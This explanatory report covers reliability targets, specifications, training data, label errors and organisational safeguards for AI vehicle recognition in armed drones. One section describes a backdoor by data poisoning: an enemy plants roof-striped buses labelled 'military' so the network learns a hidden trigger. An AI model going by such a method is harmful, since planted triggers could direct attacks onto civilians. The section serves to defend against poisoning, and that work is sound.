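IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety equipment, such as a controller that opens a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. It has four safety integrity levels. Equipment that acts only when something goes wrong has a limit per demand, and equipment that works continuously has a limit per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give these limits:

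| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand, below | Probability of failure per hour, below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The level a piece of equipment needs depends on how much it must reduce the risk. If a reactor overheats once a year and its operators can tolerate an explosion once in 1,000 years, the relief system can fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, so it needs level 3.

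Engineers can revise such a target after looking at the whole plant. The software that protects Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Littlewood reports that experts found the evidence good enough only for one in 1,000, and that a re-examination of the plant's wider safety case showed this rate was sufficient. The original target may have been stricter than the plant needed. But a developer whose system misses its target has an incentive to accept that explanation, so the justification for a weapon's required failure rate should be recorded before the results are known.

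The levels are easy to misapply to a weapon. Their limits per demand suit equipment that faces few demands, but the drone labels 10,000 objects in a sortie. If each of those counts as a demand, software that only just meets the limit for level 4 will cause about one wrongful engagement per sortie, ten times too many.

They fit better if the drone has a separate check that can veto an attack. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the classifier would send the check about ten wrongful attacks per sortie, and the check would have to stop slightly more than 99% of them. That corresponds to level 2, provided the check does not tend to fail on the same objects as the classifier.

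Each safety function's level comes with a limit on failures, but Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its part of that limit. The standard recommends methods for developing the software instead. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which developers had adequately demonstrated the rate to assessors, although they think this should be routine. A certificate for level 4 may therefore mean that the developers followed the recommended methods, without anyone having measured a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

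### The argument that data, skill and code must all be good

Once engineers have set the total allowable failure rate, they must divide it among the causes of failure. One argument, which has no standard published form, is that good training data, skilled practitioners and correct code are all necessary, because weakness in any of them is enough to spoil the result.

The closest is in Pokorni (2025), in *Reliability of artificial intelligence in civilian and military applications*. It treats an AI system as a chain of hardware, software, data and people, all of which must work. The reliability of the system is then a product:

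*R*(system) = *R*(hardware) × *R*(software) × *R*(data) × *R*(people)

Each factor is the probability that one part works, given that the parts before it do. Pokorni also gives a simpler version that ignores these conditions, and justifies it by assuming that the failures are mutually exclusive, though strictly it requires them to be independent. At very low failure rates the two assumptions give almost the same answer, because under both the total failure rate is roughly the sum of the parts' failure rates.

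Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles. His essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) lists what such work requires, including scrupulous checking of code and competent people who care about getting things right "even when nobody is watching".

The three-part argument can be reconstructed from these sources. Suppose that faults in the training data cause 100 false alarms per million non-targets, while errors in the code and mistakes by practitioners cause one each. If the causes do not overlap, the total is 102. Perfect code would reduce it to 101. Perfect code and perfect practitioners together would leave 100, which is ten times the permissible rate of 10 per million. If *D*, *S* and *C* are the failure rates due to data, lack of skill and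 code, the total lies between two limits:

the largest of *D*, *S* and *C* ≤ total ≤ *D* + *S* + *C*

The total failure rate cannot be lower than the rate from any single cause. To reach 10 per million, each of the three causes therefore has to stay at or below 10 per million, however low the other two are. If the causes do not overlap, their rates must also add up to no more than 10 per million, or about 3.3 each if divided equally.

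Dividing the allowed failure rate equally among causes is convenient but can waste effort. A commenter on the essay with experience of large cloud-computing systems wrote that beyond about three nines (99.9%), each further nine costs far more than the one before. It may be cheaper to allow 8 failures per million from the data and 1 from each of the other two causes than to reduce all three to 3.3.

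Dividing a rate also goes wrong when engineers guess one of the shares. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) illustrates this with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. In this tree, an accident happens if part C fails, or if software and a mechanical part that back each other up both fail. Part C fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the mechanical part at 1 in 100.

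Engineers often enter an implausibly low failure rate for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes part C look like the main danger. If the software really fails at a rate of 1 in 100, the backed-up pair fails together at 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as part C, so the engineers have been improving the wrong component. Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to prevent such mistakes. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) holds that quantifiable targets for software are impossible, and instead specifies how rigorously the software must be developed. Ashmore accepts that measurement will not work for every program, but shows that it can for some small ones.

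### Overlapping causes, safeguards and omissions

The three causes overlap. People label the images and write the code, so many failures due to lack of skill are also failures of data or code. Suppose data errors cause 6 false alarms per million and code errors cause 4, and that people's mistakes lie behind 8 of those 10. Adding the three figures gives 18, but the true total is 10. The lower limit still holds, since the total can't be smaller than any of its parts, but giving skill its own share of the budget doesn't work. It makes more sense to treat skill as something that raises or lowers the other shares, and an incompetent team as a common cause that can spoil both the data and the code.

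A more serious objection is that outside safeguards can stop a fault from causing a wrongful engagement, whereas the lower limit holds only if every fault that reaches the output causes one. In Ashmore's example, software with a failure rate of 1 in 100 contributes only 1 in 10,000 to the accident rate because something else backs it up. At Sizewell B, a much simpler hard-wired system backs up about 100,000 lines of code. Good data, skill and code are therefore necessary only to the extent that safeguards do not catch the errors that arise without them. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, because people also have to design and build the safeguards, and a safeguard that relies on the same training images may fail on the same objects.

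Even if all three are necessary, they may not be sufficient. Littlewood found no evidence that good development practice guarantees a particular failure rate. There was surprisingly little data on how reliable each method's products had been, and even plentiful data would give only an average, from which a new product could differ widely. Evidence of careful development therefore cannot replace measuring how often a weapon fails.

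The list also leaves out several causes:

- **Hardware.** Pokorni includes it. Electromagnetic interference, the likely source of the false missile on the Patriot's display, is one example.
- **The operator.** Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes preventing incorrect shootdowns as an essential job of the people who run automated air defences, even though their involvement slows the system down. If they do it badly, the failure rate of the whole goes up while the software stays the same.
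- **Information supplied during use.** An outdated database record, like the one behind the Minab strike, is not part of the training data.
- **The opponent.** An enemy can corrupt the training data on purpose, as Pokorni warns, or present the finished system with objects chosen to fool it. A fixed share of the budget makes little sense for this cause, because its rate depends on what the enemy finds out.
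- **The specification.** It can describe the wrong targets.

A developer can budget for failures caused by hardware, operators and information supplied during use, though the figures for the last two will be rough. Mistakes in the specification are harder to budget for because verification cannot reveal them.

### Whether anyone can write the specification

The ten lawful targets in the worked example were lawful by assumption. Suppose instead that the drone's specification is "military vehicle", and that one military vehicle in 50 on the road is a protected army ambulance. Software that made no errors would still carry out 2% of its attacks on ambulances, twice the tolerated share.

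Labels for people can hide even larger assumptions. Just Security describes reports that in Gaza, regularly changing phone numbers could count, along with other indicators, towards classifying someone as a "combatant". A system could reproduce that classification with near-perfect reliability and still pick out many people who are not combatants.

People debating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do, disagree about whether careful writing can solve such problems. In 2022 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called for hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of application. He wanted AI developers to adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions.

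Byrnes agrees that those practices are the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time, but says nobody can write such a specification for AGI. Engineers can specify a sensor because they know what it should measure, how often, how accurately and in what environment. An AGI that founded and ran a company would be valuable because it did things nobody had thought of. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a cloud-computing business, because none existed.

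Byrnes argues against specifying only what the system must not do, such as break the law. He says a clever system that follows the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, while for one that follows their spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Either way, nobody knows how to build a system that obeys reliably.

One commenter, who broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI, noted that AI companies already write very long specifications for their chatbots and keep extending them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents one such specification, covering how the company's models should behave in a wide range of situations. This proves that people can write long specifications, but not that a model will follow everything in them.

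Another commenter proposed aiming for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate for a single language model output. Byrnes compared this to designing a car for a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain.

Others suggested ways to work without a complete specification. One of them recommended the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which start from the outcomes to avoid and the conditions in which they could happen. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, the device being outdoors in a thunderstorm already counts as a failure. Anton Troynikov argued that engineers should work with properties they understand, such as a system's power supply. They may be unable to predict what an AGI will do, but they can build a reliable switch that cuts the power to its data centre.

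A weapon with one narrow function is much closer to Byrnes's sensor than to an artificial Bezos. Its developers can specify that it may attack only four listed types of vehicle, inside a marked area and before a certain hour. A clock can enforce the time limit, and satellite navigation can enforce the area limit unless the enemy jams or falsifies the signal. Neither limit requires the software to recognise anything, so both suit the approach that Leveson and Troynikov favour. Byrnes's objection to the indoor track still applies to recognising the vehicles, which may be burnt, camouflaged or half hidden behind a wall.

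"Attack only lawful targets" is harder to specify. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on whether a crew is trying to surrender, or on how many civilians are nearby and how much the attack would achieve. Nobody has reduced those judgements to rules that a classifier could apply to an image, so whoever sets the requirement must again choose between the letter and the spirit of the prohibition.

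Specification writers can narrow the permission until it covers almost no vehicles that the law protects, but each restriction also spares some enemies. If an army's ambulances are all built on one model of truck, removing that model from the list of permitted targets protects every ambulance and every supply truck of that model.

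## Training data that covers the conditions of use

The network that recognises vehicles for a drone learns from examples, however narrowly its developers word the drone's permission to attack. If it may mistake no more than 1 in 100,000 civilian vehicles for military ones, the examples have to include very rare cases. Suppose one civilian vehicle in 100,000 is a dark green fire engine, and the network always labels it "military" because the training data included none. That error alone uses up the whole allowance. If the requirement were only 99% accuracy, the developers could leave a thousand such gaps in the training data.

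Random collection closes these gaps slowly. A million randomly collected vehicles would include about ten of these fire engines, and finding 1,000 would take 100 million vehicles. A test set of 100,000 vehicles has a 37% chance of containing none. Developers therefore have to decide in advance what to look for.

### Conditions, factors and counts

Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper* (2024) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes how to cover the conditions of use in training data. It applies to machine learning that assists or cooperates with people. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that a trained model will perform as intended, including on data it was not trained on.

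Developers first define the operating conditions as parameters with ranges. For the drone, these might be an altitude of 200 to 800 metres, daylight, visibility above three kilometres and no snow on the ground. One range can depend on another, so the maximum altitude might be lower in haze. EASA wants people who know the whole system to review the list. It gives developers no further guidance on how to define these conditions, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method.

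Other factors change what the sensor receives. EASA's examples include brightness, contrast and blur from a vibrating camera. The drone's developers would add viewing angle, dust, paint, damage and trees that hide half of a vehicle.

The developers then decide how many examples each combination needs. One method EASA suggests is to divide the conditions into cells and count the examples in each. With 20 vehicle types, six viewing angles, five kinds of weather, four heights of the sun, four distances and three degrees of concealment, there are 28,800 cells, or 2.88 million images at 100 per cell. Adding ten kinds of background raises the total to 28.8 million. Developers can remove impossible cells and put more images into those where a mistake would kill civilians. They can also require only that every pair of values appears in the data, but may then miss a fault that appears only when three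 conditions occur together.

A grid with data in every cell can still overstate coverage. A hundred frames of one truck from one video fill a cell but teach the network little more than a single frame would. The grid also contains only the factors someone listed, and EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background. EASA wants the data to follow the right distribution as well, which conflicts with filling every cell equally. A developer can include extra examples from the rare cells for training, but must reweight any overall failure rate measured on such data to match the operational profile.

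Statistical theory offers little help with the numbers. One formula that EASA cites limits the gap between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in use. With probability 1 − *δ*, the gap is smaller than:

√[(*d* × log(2*N*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

*N* is the number of training examples, and *d*, the VC dimension, measures how complex a pattern that type of model can fit. Even if *d* were only 1,000, guaranteeing a gap below 1 in 100,000 would take about 270 trillion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks, so in practice the number of examples is based on expert judgement and test results.

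### Real, staged and simulated data

Recordings from the actual road contain the real mix of vehicles and the real camera's noise, but few rare cases. An army may also have no recordings from a road it has never flown over. EASA also warns against relying on a single source of data, and warns that errors can arise when the cameras used in development differ from those in service.

Developers can stage rare cases to collect training data on them. For example, soldiers can drive a borrowed fire engine past a camera in the rain, and the recording can be labeled correctly because the type of vehicle is already known. But staged data has limited variety. Ten trucks filmed on one test range provide only ten paint jobs and one kind of grass, and soldiers following a plan drive differently from families fleeing a battle.

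A graphics program can render the fire engine in every cell of the grid, with exact labels. It can also help find failures before the system is used. But its images contain only what its makers put in. If they left out mud, the network never learns about it, and a test on images from the same program will not reveal the omission. EASA therefore prefers real data for the test set, with simulated data added where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond an aircraft's flight limits.

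Cleaning the collected data can undo some of this work. EASA lists removing presumed outliers as a source of error. Someone may delete a dark green fire engine because it looks like a mistake in the data.

### How label errors limit a test

If 0.5% of the labels in a test set of 100,000 vehicles are wrong, a network that meets the target will appear to make about 501 errors, of which 500 are label errors and one is real, while a network ten times worse will appear to make about 510. Nobody knows the number of label errors precisely enough to tell the two networks apart, so the test cannot demonstrate that a network meets the target until someone re-checks the labels.

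An error rate of 0.5% is realistic even for easy tasks. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten standard test sets, then showed each flagged item to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate was 0.54% in CIFAR-10, which has ten simple classes such as ships and dogs, and 0.15%, or 150 labels in 100,000, in MNIST, which contains handwritten digits.

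Those figures were minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged. The method found that about 6% of the labels were wrong in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at about 12%, after trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 images from scratch. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including snakes that only an expert can tell apart, so a two-way choice between "military" and "not military" should produce fewer errors.

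Wrong labels can also hide false positives. POPE tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture. After *RePOPE* (2025) corrected POPE's labels, the number of false positives almost doubled for most models on one of POPE's three subsets and fell slightly on another. The ranking of the models also changed considerably.

Re-checking can be limited to the vehicles where the network and the label disagree, rather than all 100,000, since many of those cases will be label errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels on the validation images. Among the images that all 66 got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images.

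The shortcut fails when the label and the network share a mistake. If labellers mistook one model of ambulance for an army truck and the network learned from their labels, the test shows no error and the drone attacks those ambulances. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks copied systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. Networks tolerate random mistakes in the training data fairly well. To find false alarms, it is better to re-check every vehicle that the network labels "military", whatever its original label. If 1% of the traffic is military, that is about 1,000 vehicles.

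People who re-check labels also make mistakes. If two labellers each got 0.5% of images wrong, independently of each other, both would be wrong on 2.5 images in 100,000, which is still above the target. The true figure is higher because labellers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images. Guo compared two separate human relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agreed on only 86% of images about whether the original label was right.

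Looking at the same picture again may therefore not show whether its label is correct. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can barely distinguish from the American sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues corrected the label after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The drone's developers could similarly have someone stand at the roadside during filming and record what each vehicle is.

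Their annotators also could not work from fixed instructions, because new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team repeatedly revised its definitions and rechecked finished images. A drone team would face the same problem with a civilian pickup that has a machine gun bolted to the back. On a set of difficult images where the annotators disagreed with OpenAI's GPT-4o, they accepted its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models label better together than either does alone, but warn that if the model being tested also labels the images, the test may measure only the model's agreement with itself.

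Sets of hard cases need the most careful labels. Developers often build them by keeping the images that existing models get wrong, which also collects images with wrong labels. Of the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, only 11% were the hard cases such a developer wants, showing a single, correctly labelled object. In the published set ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures from those the models had failed on, and about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

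### The separate test set and the record of origins

EASA asks for three data sets: one to train the model, one to compare versions during development, and one for the final test. No item in the test set may appear in the other two. This rule is too weak for video, because nearly identical neighbouring frames can still end up in different sets. Keeping all data from each flight, or preferably each vehicle, in a single set is safer and also prevents some of the accidental leaks between sets.

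Developers also have to be able to trace every item back to its source and reproduce each change they made to it. If a labeller confused two vehicles, developers can use these records to find the images they need to check again. The *JARVIS D 5.4 Whitepaper on Dataset Creation* (2026), from a European aviation research project, extends this record-keeping to how a data set is maintained after its first use.

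The record is also a defence against planted data. An enemy might slip 100 images into a training set of a million, each showing a bus with a yellow stripe on its roof and labelled "military". The network may then learn to treat the stripe as the mark of a target. A random audit of 1,000 images has only about a 10% chance of including a planted one, and an ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem because its buses have no stripe. The enemy could then paint the stripe on real buses and blame the other side for the attacks. Planted images could also teach the network to ignore army trucks that carry a certain mark.

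EASA calls such deliberate changes data set poisoning and covers them with separate security objectives. It also requires mechanisms that keep data from being corrupted in storage or transmission. A developer who records where data came from can remove everything from a supplier later found to be compromised. The record does little against a trusted employee who plants false labels, so items that could train the network to attack something need a second, independent labeller.

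### Accuracy outside the familiar data

Even a modest shift in the data lowers accuracy. Guo recounts that in 2019 researchers collected a new test set by following ImageNet's procedure, and every model did worse on it. Some of that loss may come from bad labels, since 67% of the new images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled.

Volkov and colleagues tested newer models on their corrected labels. They measured one kind of shift using 410 pictures in which the object was a toy, a drawing or another artificial version of the real thing. They also cut out each labelled object and showed the models only the cutout, to see how much the models relied on surroundings. The table gives accuracy on full images and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, under each condition.

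| Model | Full images | Toys, drawings and similar | Largest object only | Every object, tightly cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (general-purpose model) | 75.4% | −1.6 | −5.6 | −15.7 |
| SigLIP2-g (trained on images with text) | 89.0% | −3.8 | −6.8 | −17.6 |
| EffNetV2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 88.3% | −9.8 | −8.7 | −24.6 |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 91.4% | −4.2 | −10.8 | −33.5 |

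With only 410 pictures, a change of one or two points on toys and drawings could be chance, but EffNetV2's drop of almost ten points is too large to be chance. EVA-02 was the most accurate model on full images, but it lost the most accuracy when the images were cropped tightly to remove the surroundings, and it scored slightly below Gemma 4 on those crops.

The last column exaggerates the effect of background. Many of the crops show small objects that are hard to recognise anyway, and scoring on full images was more lenient because naming any object in the picture counted as correct. The losses of 6 to 11 points on the largest object are probably a better guide, and they are still thousands of times larger than an error budget of 1 in 100,000.

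Background cues can still mislead models that combine vision and language. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on questions about real images and found that even the best frequently relied on misleading associations. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models resist associations they had not seen in training, but their overall performance fell. A weapon's developers would have to find out whether such a drop meant more missed targets or more false alarms.

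Part of the cause is that ordinary photographs often show objects in the same typical settings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in MSCOCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. The drone's developers can weaken the link between object and setting by filming army trucks in supermarket car parks and school buses at checkpoints. They should then compare error rates across backgrounds. If the network mistakes 1 in 100,000 buses on city streets for military vehicles but 1 in 1,000 outside barracks, it has learned to treat barracks as evidence that a vehicle is military.

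### The status of the aviation guidance

EASA's guidance on data is detailed but not yet binding. EASA made its first formal proposal for AI rules on November 10, 2025 (EASA, 2026), in response to the European Union's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

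A new version of the *Concept Paper* is also in draft, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until August 12. The draft extends the guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation, so it is more relevant than Issue 02 to systems with lethal authority.

Industry is writing its own standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies responsible, expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on December 31, 2026. Weapons developers can borrow from all of these documents, but EASA regulates civil aviation and cannot require them to.

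### Enemy vehicles and changing appearances

Military developers need photographs of objects that the enemy hides, a problem with no real equivalent in civil aviation. An army can film its own trucks every day, but it may have only 300 pictures of a new enemy rocket launcher, most of them showing it freshly painted at a parade with a crowd in the background. A network trained on these pictures may miss the same launcher when it is muddy and parked under trees.

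A classifier that misses an unfamiliar launcher only spares a target, but the usual remedy can endanger civilians. The classifier gives each vehicle a score, and developers choose the score above which it counts as "military". If they lower that threshold to catch unfamiliar launchers, the classifier will also label more cranes and fuel tankers as military. Simulated launchers can add variety to the training data, but only as far as the modellers know what the real ones look like from every side.

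Opponents also change their appearance once they know software is searching for them. Camouflage already defeats much of the automatic targeting in Ukraine. If crews weld metal cages over their tanks, developers can film caged tanks and retrain the network. But if the enemy starts carrying rockets in white delivery vans, training the network to label those vans "military" would put real delivery drivers at risk. More training data cannot solve this problem if the rockets are hidden and both kinds of van look the same from the air.

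Retraining also takes time. EASA does not accept models that keep learning while in service, and the reason to avoid this is even stronger for weapons, because an enemy could feed them misleading examples. Each change in the enemy's appearance therefore requires new images, checked labels and another test. If that takes three months and the enemy repaints its vehicles every month, the network will always be out of date.

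In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) urges the Pentagon to invest in test environments and in red teams, whose members play the opponent. Such a team could film new disguises on real vehicles before an enemy tries them. Even if the team did not predict every disguise, any that fooled the network on the test range would at least show commanders which vehicles the network cannot yet recognise.

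## Skilled practitioners and organisations that catch errors

A drone's developers can have excellent data and still misjudge how well their network works. A programming mistake often stops a program with an error message, but a badly designed test still produces a number, usually one that overstates the network's performance. It takes skill to notice the error.

### Mistakes that leave no error message

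Data leakage is a flaw in how people collect, sample or prepare data that gives a model clues it will not have in real use. Splitting one video between the training and test sets causes it, and backgrounds that match across the two sets can too. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, examined MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles on which modern networks score about 99%. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a narrow frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

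On a newer image dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle, a network scored 97% on held-out images from the places in its training data and 23% on images from new places. Hiding the background raised the score in new places to 31%, so the background had caused some of the errors.

Adding training data can also make a network less accurate. Shaya trained a network on images from the test's viewing angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. The network recognised those few only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it had no images from that angle for any type. It mostly mistook them for types it had been trained on from that angle. Similarly, a drone team that adds overhead pictures of army trucks but none of buses could make its network more likely to label a bus "military".

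The metric developers use to compare models can favour the more dangerous one. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 vehicles are military. Network A misses 20 of them and raises 30 false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.95%. Network B misses 200 and raises one false alarm, so its accuracy is 99.8%. A team that goes by accuracy will choose A, and the drone will attack 30 civilian vehicles instead of one. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found that the choice of metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of 2,047 data sets, all of them tables rather than images.

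Developers should use the final test set only once. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of its network on the same 100,000 civilian vehicles and keeps the best. The limit is one false alarm per 100,000 vehicles, but every version has a true rate of three. Each version has a 20% chance of raising at most one false alarm in the test by luck. If the versions' errors are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least one version appears to meet the limit. Versions trained on the same data share many errors, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 20% unless the versions are nearly identical.

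Roth measured such effects with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random target above a random non-target. Choosing a model by its test results raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and keeping the luckiest of ten random starting points raised it by 0.045. Using test data to rescale the inputs, a mistake that textbooks stress more, made almost no difference. The effect of lucky starting points disappeared in data sets of 5,000 examples. This offers little reassurance about the drone, whose test result depends on about three errors among 100,000 vehicles. Errors this rare also barely affect AUC, which would fall by only 0.0001 if ten civilian vehicles in 100,000 got the highest scores of all.

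The score threshold for an attack has the same weakness. Developers might set it at the second-highest score among 100,000 civilian vehicles, so that only one scores higher. The measured false-alarm rate is then 1 in 100,000, but there is a 20% chance that the true rate is above 3 in 100,000.

Skill also shows in how people react to a surprisingly good result. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy, overly smooth learning curves and no confusion between classes as typical signs of data leakage. An inexperienced team may take all of these as evidence that the system works well.

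### Leakage across the sciences

Experts make these mistakes too. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. In one of those papers, the inputs to a model that predicted high blood pressure included whether the patient took drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan sort eight types of leakage into three groups: developers may fail to keep training and test data apart, let the model use information it should not have, or test it on cases that differ from those their claim is about.

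Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After the two researchers corrected the data leakage in these papers, the complex models were no longer substantially better.

Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Reviewers had found problems in 156 of 171 law papers and in all 17 papers on satellite imaging. The list can't be used to estimate how common leakage is in general, because it covers only fields where somebody looked for it and found it. It probably undercounts leakage within those fields, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. Reading the civil war papers would not have been enough to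 expose their errors. Narayanan has made several such mistakes and expects to make more.

Later work has measured more of these effects and found new sources of leakage. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), duplicates shared between training and test data raised AUC by about 0.015 on average across eight data sets. Many networks now start from a model that someone else trained on a huge image collection, which may include the test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports such overlaps for every benchmark it covers. In medicine, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) identifies several models whose developers presented results on a fully contaminated test set as external validation. A drone team can avoid such overlaps by testing on photographs it took itself and never published.

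### Neglected data work

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who built AI for uses such as cancer detection and road safety. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a data problem that causes further damage later in a project, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in the same project.

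The most common trigger, which 54.7% reported, was that the physical world was messier than the training data. Wind and rain moved cameras, and specks of dust on images made a model for detecting eye disease fail. Some of these faults took two to three years to appear. The second most common, which 43.4% reported, was too little knowledge of the field the system was meant for. One Indian team built software to predict where poachers would strike. After patrollers disputed the locations, the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. Conflicting rewards (32.1%) and poor documentation (20.8%) were less common.

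Interviewees said work on models led to publications and jobs, while data work was slow and hard to get credit for. Their courses had used small, clean data sets and taught little about collecting data or training labellers.

These percentages are self-reported, and the researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts, so the percentages are poor estimates for the industry as a whole. The poaching case is still a plausible warning for weapons developers, because a soldier who knows that medics in a certain region drive repainted army trucks may never meet the engineer who trains the network.

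More recent interviews suggest that the problem is as much about organisation as individual skill. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, more than half of them in automotive and safety-critical AI. Teams were responsible for particular data sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the connections between them. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct.

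### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Researchers have long disagreed about whether any organisation can reliably catch such defects. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in systems that are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that a small fault spreads before anyone can step in.

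*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains why better organisation may not help. Faults that spread fast, as they do in tightly coupled systems, call for central control. This conflicts with the need for people on the spot who understand the equipment and are free to act when unforeseen faults occur. In 1979 American missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet attack, partly because somebody loaded training data just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. A fleet of drones that share one program and fire without human approval would also be tightly coupled.

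Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied organisations that seemed to escape this fate, including nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised what these organisations had in common as five habits. The table is based on Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) and adds an invented example for a drone team.

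| Habit | What people do | Example for a drone team |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every failure and near miss, and treat a quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough | Investigate each false alarm in an exercise, though no weapon was loaded |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people with different backgrounds who challenge each other's explanations | Ask a mechanic and a medic why the network took an ambulance for a supply truck |
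| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that always knows what the system is doing and whether its known inputs explain it | Find out why the share of "military" labels doubled overnight |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising when something unexpected happens | Rehearse recalling the fleet with the main radio link down |
| Under-specified structure | Let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations | Let a junior labeller stop a software release |

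Dietterich's slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, list deference to expertise as the fifth habit. In a crisis, the person who can solve the problem takes over, whatever their rank. This directly answers Perrow, because it lets an organisation run centrally on ordinary days and locally in an emergency.

### The Vincennes and the Aegis crews

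The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, is the main example of these habits applied to an automated weapon. Scharre tells its history in *Army of None* (2018).

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz. An F-14 fighter and an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off close together from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. The ship's crew confused the two on their radar screens. The fighter turned away, while the airliner stayed on its normal route towards the ship and transmitted its identification signal. The crew sent several radio warnings and got no answer. The captain believed a fighter was attacking and ordered his crew to fire, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

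Scharre attributes the shootdown to human error by a crew with too much information to process, and thinks well-written rules for automatic fire would have spared the airliner. *Machine Failing* traces the accident further back, to how the Navy specified the software and to weak contact between its developers and the crews who used it. Both explanations can be true, since a poor display makes an overloaded crew more likely to confuse two aircraft.

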